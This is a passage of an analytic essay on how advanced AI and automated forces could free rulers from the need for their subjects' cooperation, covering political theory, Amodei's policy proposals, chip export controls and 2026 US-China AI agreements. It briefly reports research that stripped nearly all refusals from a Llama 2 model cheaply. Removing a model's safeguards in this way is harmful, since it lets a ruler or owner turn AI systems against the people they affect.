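Two decent governments that trusted each other would both keep human forces. A malevolent ruler prefers to automate his forces whether or not his rival does, and a decent government facing him does better to automate too. One malevolent ruler can therefore lead other countries to replace the soldiers who might have refused to fire on their own people. Citizens of those countries would still have courts and elections, but less protection if a later leader ignored those institutions.

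A ruler with no rivals might automate too. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, as long as someone can control them, do not take bribes or build up power of their own, which would appeal to any ruler who distrusts his staff. Rivalry therefore mainly affects how fast a ruler automates. It may even slow automation in some respects, because a state in a hard contest needs its engineers and factory workers until machines can replace them, and so must avoid antagonising them.

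### At what point each restraint fails

How much protection subjects keep depends on how far automation has gone. The table covers present systems and two forecasts. Under partial automation, AI does most office work and monitoring, but people still do most physical work and carry the weapons. Under near-full automation, machines do almost all production, policing and fighting.

| Restraint on the ruler | Present systems | Partial automation | Near-full automation |
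|---|---|---|---|
| He needs people for war and revenue | Intact | Weakened | Gone |
| He loses something when people leave | Intact | Weakened, except for scarce specialists | Gone |
| His subjects can learn from other countries and act on it | Weakened where surveillance is heavy | Weakened further | Probably gone |
| Oppression makes his state weaker | Mostly intact | Weakened | Mostly gone |

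The first column refers to states where these restraints worked to begin with, and they hardly did in North Korea. The third restraint weakens first because surveillance only has to make organising too dangerous, which does not require machines that can farm or fight. Facial recognition already helps with this.

The last restraint may never disappear completely. Even with an automated army, a tyrant who punished people for bringing bad news could lose a war through ignorance. But he could fix this by listening to a few advisers or to better software, without treating anyone else more kindly.

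Much depends on which kind of work machines take over first. If they replaced workers long before police, millions of unemployed people would face officers who might sympathise with them, and a ruler might have to make concessions. The Chinese purchases suggest that surveillance may instead come well before robots that can do most jobs. A general strike could then still do a ruler great damage for some years, but his police would probably find the organisers before it began.

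## Arrangements that would protect subjects as well as states

Subjects whose ruler no longer needs them would have to depend for protection on outsiders, or on limits to his power that he could not remove. Outside help raises the old moral question of whether a state keeps its right to be left alone when its government tyrannises the people living there.

### Whose independence non-intervention protects

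In "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who will not fight their own oppressors cannot keep a liberty that foreigners hand them. He thought that only the struggle shows whether they want freedom enough, and that it also teaches them to defend it. He made an exception for people facing a foreign conqueror or "a native tyranny upheld by foreign arms", because their defeat would not show whether they wanted freedom enough. He thought Britain would have been right to help the Hungarians in 1849, when a Russian army came to Austria's aid. Mill applied his rule against intervention only among nations he considered civilised, which excluded India, a country he had spent his career helping Britain to govern.

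The American political theorist Michael Walzer built on Mill in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In his view, a state's independence protects the common life its people have made over generations and their chance to argue or fight about how to govern themselves. Foreigners rarely know a country well enough to judge whether its government suits its people, so they should presume that it does. Walzer allows intervention when a people is fighting to secede, when another power has already intervened in a civil war, or when a government massacres or enslaves people, but not against an ordinary dictatorship. He later added the expulsion of very large numbers of people to the grounds for intervention.

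Gerald Doppelt objected in 1978 that Walzer uses "state" both for a people and for whoever rules them, so a right belonging to the people protects a government that may be their worst enemy. David Luban made a similar point in 1980 by distinguishing the agreement that makes people a community from the agreement by which they accept a government. A police state may rule a real community that never accepted it. Luban wrote that such a government fits its people as the sole of a boot comes to fit a face. Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), rejected the comparison between states and persons that underlies much of the doctrine of nonintervention. He argued that persons deserve to be left alone because they can choose how to live, but that a state deserves the same respect only if its institutions are just or are more likely to become just without interference.

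The critics are correct about who holds the right, and advanced AI strengthens their case. Mill's test assumes that determined people have some chance of winning. If a ruler's machines can find the organisers of a revolt before they meet, the revolt can fail however much the people love liberty, so its failure is not evidence that they don't love it enough.

Walzer's defence has a similar difficulty. Replying to his critics in 1980, he imagined that Algeria's revolution had produced a harsh regime, and that Sweden could turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats by adding a chemical to their water supply. He thought Sweden should not do so, because it would destroy a political and religious culture that the Algerians had made for themselves, even if they never missed that culture. But a ruler who shaped his subjects' opinions with AI propaganda would do much the same to them.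 It is hard to see why foreigners should then presume that his government suits his people. Yet Walzer's exceptions would not cover him unless he massacred or enslaved people.

Beitz accepted that there could still be practical reasons to leave an unjust state alone, and these are often strong. An invasion may kill the people it is meant to save, money meant for them may go to the regime, and outsiders may not learn of hidden atrocities until it is too late.

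### Autocracy without aggression

Some of Amodei's critics argue that he is wrong to worry about autocracy, because it is an internal characteristic of a country and other states should fear only aggression. They add that treating a peaceful autocracy as an enemy may frighten it into arming, creating the danger that the hostility was meant to prevent.

If a ruler watches, jails and tortures his subjects but never sends a soldier abroad, the claim is mostly right as advice to his neighbours about their own safety, but it offers his subjects nothing. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. He and these critics therefore agree about who is in danger, but disagree about whether that danger gives other countries a reason to act.

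A government that has no reason to fear a ruler may still have good reason not to sell him surveillance cameras, because he could use them against his own subjects. He can also harm people abroad without attacking anyone. Amodei says China exports surveillance technology to other autocratic states, whose subjects then live under it. A successor with the same cameras may also be less peaceful.

### Deudney on anarchy and hierarchy

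In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney treats security between states and security within them as one subject. He argues that people need protection both from anarchy, in which nobody restrains rival armed groups, and from hierarchy, in which nobody restrains the ruler. As weapons become more destructive and reach further, people need some common authority over a wider area. But an authority strong enough to stop them from killing one another is also strong enough to kill them. Deudney proposes a republican union whose parts restrain one another without any becoming master of the rest.

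His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war and foreign policy separately but kept their militias. The federal army stayed small, and several branches of government shared control of it. The Constitution guaranteed each state protection against invasion and a republican form of government, so in principle the union protected a state's people as well as its borders.

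In practice, the American union left out the people who most needed protection. By 1860, Americans held nearly four million people in slavery. The Constitution promised the states help against "domestic Violence", and in 1859 federal marines captured John Brown when he tried to start a slave revolt in Virginia. Enslaved people had no vote, no militia and no standing in most courts, so the restraints that other Americans placed on one another did little for them. Deudney's theory correctly identifies the dangers of insecurity between states and tyranny within them, but restraints at both levels protect only people who have some part in imposing them.

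### Guarantees that depend on a ruler's conduct

A proposal helps subjects if it changes what their ruler expects to gain or lose by mistreating them, or takes away his means of doing so. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, repression gained the ruler 50 and lost him 20 at home, a net gain of 30. He valued his throne at 200. The last row of the table adds a case in which his allies defend him only while he treats his people decently.

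| Ruler's allies | Risk of conquest if he rules mildly | Risk if he represses | Expected loss from the added risk | Net gain from repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 40 | −10 |
| Stay whatever he does | 2% | 5% | 6 | +24 |
| Leave if he represses | 2% | 40% | 76 | −46 |

The conditional guarantee restrains him more than having no allies, because he now has something valuable to lose. But he must believe the threat. If *q* is the chance that his allies would leave, his expected loss is 6 + 70*q*, which exceeds 30 only when *q* is above about 0.34.

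Allies often need each other too much to make membership depend on how a government treats its subjects. The treaty that founded NATO in 1949 refers to democracy and individual liberty, but Portugal, then a dictatorship, was a founding member, partly because the Americans wanted bases in the Azores. Greece remained a member under the military government of 1967 to 1974. The imperial courts and the Helsinki agreement also attached conditions to a ruler's position, and both worked best on rulers who wanted something from the people applying those conditions.

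The threat of losing his allies may not deter a sadistic ruler. If repression were worth 150 to him, he would gain 130 before counting the risk of conquest, and would continue even if he were certain to lose his allies. The largest AI powers might not need anyone's guarantee, so this remedy is better suited to the states that depend on them.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring and restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places, though it exempts national security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use in the United States, including by police, and stopping the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk from companies for surveillance. Where the armed forces do use such weapons, he wants the weapons to respond to court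 orders and legislation as well as to commanders. Judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse to break the law, because they fear "AI henchmen" that would break it for whoever they serve. They consider this design especially important in government, where a leader with AI henchmen could do without officials who might refuse.

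In 1956, an Israeli border police commander ordered his men to shoot Arab villagers found outside after a curfew, although many were at work and had not heard of it. At Kafr Qasim, police killed nearly fifty people on their way home. Officers in nearby villages disobeyed the same order and let people through. An Israeli court later held that soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. If the police had been copies of one AI system, they would probably all have refused or all have obeyed, depending on how somebody had trained it, perhaps years earlier.

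A tyrant can get round this in two ways. He can change the law, as Hitler did after the Enabling Act of 1933 let his cabinet legislate without parliament. A machine that followed the law would then serve him. Or he can retrain the machine. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. Developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but someone who owns the system and employs its engineers has many advantages in removing them.

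These limits therefore need to be in place before a malevolent ruler takes power, and to be controlled by people he cannot quickly dismiss. They might defeat a coup, when a few days' delay can be decisive, but a ruler with years of undisturbed control would probably remove the limits.

### Capable AI for the public

Amodei also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. If a tax office used AI to search ten years of a shopkeeper's payments for fraud, she could use an equally capable system to check the office's reasoning. She might still lack the office's data, and judges would have to be willing to hear her. This could make arbitrary prosecution considerably harder in a country with independent courts, but it would do little to restrain a ruler who tells judges what to decide.

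People could also use AI outside the courts, to translate foreign news, write secure software or document abuses. A downloaded model keeps working when a government blocks foreign websites. To restrain the ruler in the example, such tools would have to raise his cost of repression from 20 to more than 50. That seems unlikely while he has data centres and his subjects have only laptops, especially if his police can search their homes. It is more plausible early on, before he has automated much of his police.

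### A taboo on AI-enabled repression

Amodei wants democracies to limit their own conduct first, then use that precedent to build an international taboo. He suggests that large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, could in certain cases count as crimes against humanity. He also describes a stronger position, that autocracy may become as unworkable after powerful AI as feudalism did after the industrial revolution. That position would reverse Walzer's presumption, because foreigners would treat every autocracy as unfit for its people.

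The statute of the International Criminal Court covers murder, torture and unlawful imprisonment when they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It does not name surveillance or propaganda. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the court, so prosecuting their officials would be difficult even under a revised statute.

The taboo against chemical weapons is a useful precedent because it applies to what a government does at home. In August 2013 Syria's government fired nerve gas into suburbs of Damascus, killing at least several hundred people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange a deal in which Syria joined the convention banning such weapons and gave up 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The threat changed Bashar al-Assad's calculation for a time, but international investigators found that his forces used nerve gas again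 in 2017. His government killed far more people with ordinary bombs and in prisons, which the taboo did not cover.

A taboo on AI-enabled repression would be harder to establish than the norm against conquest. Most governments benefit when others promise not to take their land, but a tyrant gains nothing from a rule about how he treats his subjects. Even decent governments may dislike the scrutiny, which was Bull's explanation for why governments stay silent about how others treat their citizens. Governments would have to want the rule for their people's sake, perhaps to protect them from later governments.

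### Denying chips

Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks refusing to sell them to China may be the single most important measure available. He writes that China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that the decisive period is likely to fall within those years. If he is right, export controls could keep the Chinese government from building the most powerful systems first.

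They would do less about surveillance, which needs fewer chips. Suppose that a billion people each write 50 short messages a day, or about 1,500 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A small model with 10 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^10 operations per token, so reading everything would take

10^9 × 1,500 × 2 × 10^10 = 3 × 10^22 operations a day.

Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that rate, it could perform about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so fewer than a thousand chips would be enough to read the messages. A model 100 times as large would need nearly 90,000 chips, and processing recorded speech or video would take many more. Chip controls could therefore limit how well a government analyses its people's messages, but they probably couldn't stop it from reading them.

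China can still buy the H200 chip with American licences, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while trying to develop their own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

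A general ban on chip sales denies a ruler the chips but gives him no reason to behave better, because freeing prisoners would not end it. Narrower controls can at least target repression. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted sales to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies for their part in abuses in Xinjiang. A supplier that offered to restore sales in return for specific reforms would be using chips as Senator Jackson used trade, with the same risk that the other government would refuse the reforms and go without.

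### Predominance by a democratic coalition

Amodei would combine these measures in a coalition of democracies. Members would defend one another, share chips and AI's economic and medical benefits, and deny chips to adversaries. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. He hopes most countries, and ideally all, would eventually find membership too attractive to refuse. If the coalition came to dominate powerful AI, he argues, it could contain autocracies and limit their worst abuses. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within.

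The prospect of membership could influence some rulers. In 1997 the European Union left Slovakia out of its first round of membership talks with former Communist countries because of how Vladimír Mečiar's government treated its opponents. Slovak voters removed him the next year, and the country joined in 2004. The hope of joining gave his opponents a strong argument, though he also lost for other reasons. The Union had less influence over governments once they had joined, as its long dispute with Hungary showed. Amodei's coalition could have the same weakness, since every member would keep full authority over its own affairs and he names no body to decide whether a member had broken its promise.

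A ruler who would never accept the conditions might still fear the coalition's strength. In the earlier example, an outsider would attack a ruler with allies only if it valued victory at more than 200. If predominance raised the outsider's chance of winning to 0.9 and cut its cost of war to 10, it would attack for anything worth more than about 11 (10 ÷ 0.9). That would make a rescue much more likely. It would also make a war for profit or revenge more likely, so the ruler's subjects would have to trust the coalition to liberate them.

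Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a state could race for it without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries did not understand the danger, could not detect the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. Otherwise, its adversaries might attack the project, as under MAIM, perhaps with small nuclear weapons. A coalition seeking predominance would face this risk while it was ahead but not yet safe from attack.

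The members might also change. Amodei warns that the safeguards that keep governments from turning their armed forces and intelligence services on their own people are already eroding in some democracies, and that a government could evade the remaining ones because AI needs so few operators. If a malevolent leader took over the strongest member, no outside power could contain him, and the other members could do it only if several of them had enough chips and weapons of their own.

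A predominant state also will not necessarily use its power to protect people in other countries. In 1993, when the United States had no equal, President Clinton made China's normal trade terms conditional on progress in human rights. A year later he dropped the condition, although he acknowledged that China had not made the progress he asked for.

Amodei's company competes with the Chinese companies he wants to deprive of chips, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but does not refute it. Unlike most arguments for an even balance, his argument deals directly with the subjects' problem. Under his solution, they would depend on several governments' goodwill instead of one government's restraint. This is a clear improvement only if the coalition remains willing to help and unable to abuse its strength.

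### What governments agreed in 2026

In September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document with no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The signatories promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

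The risks listed in the White House AI accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and AI systems that break into other computers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the wording, and none of the quoted commitments limits what a government may do to its own people with the companies' systems. The companies are to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", but a surveillance system that did what its government customer intended would meet that standard.

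The United States and China announced their own arrangement the same month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted clause mentions domestic use, though both come from longer statements. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China described the arrangement as part of an eight-point consensus that also dealt with tariffs. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover incidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack on a hospital, but they did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive rules for AI.

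On 10 November, Bessent said the next talks should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails". As of 21 November, neither government had explained what these would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

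The one detail Bessent gave, as quoted in The Straits Times, was that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If this covered soldiers sent against a country's own people, as China's army was in 1989, it might preserve some chance that somebody would refuse. But Bessent's wording requires only one human being, who could be the ruler giving the order. Amodei fears that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". To protect subjects, such a rule would have to apply to police as well as armies and require the consent of several people whom the ruler could not dismiss.
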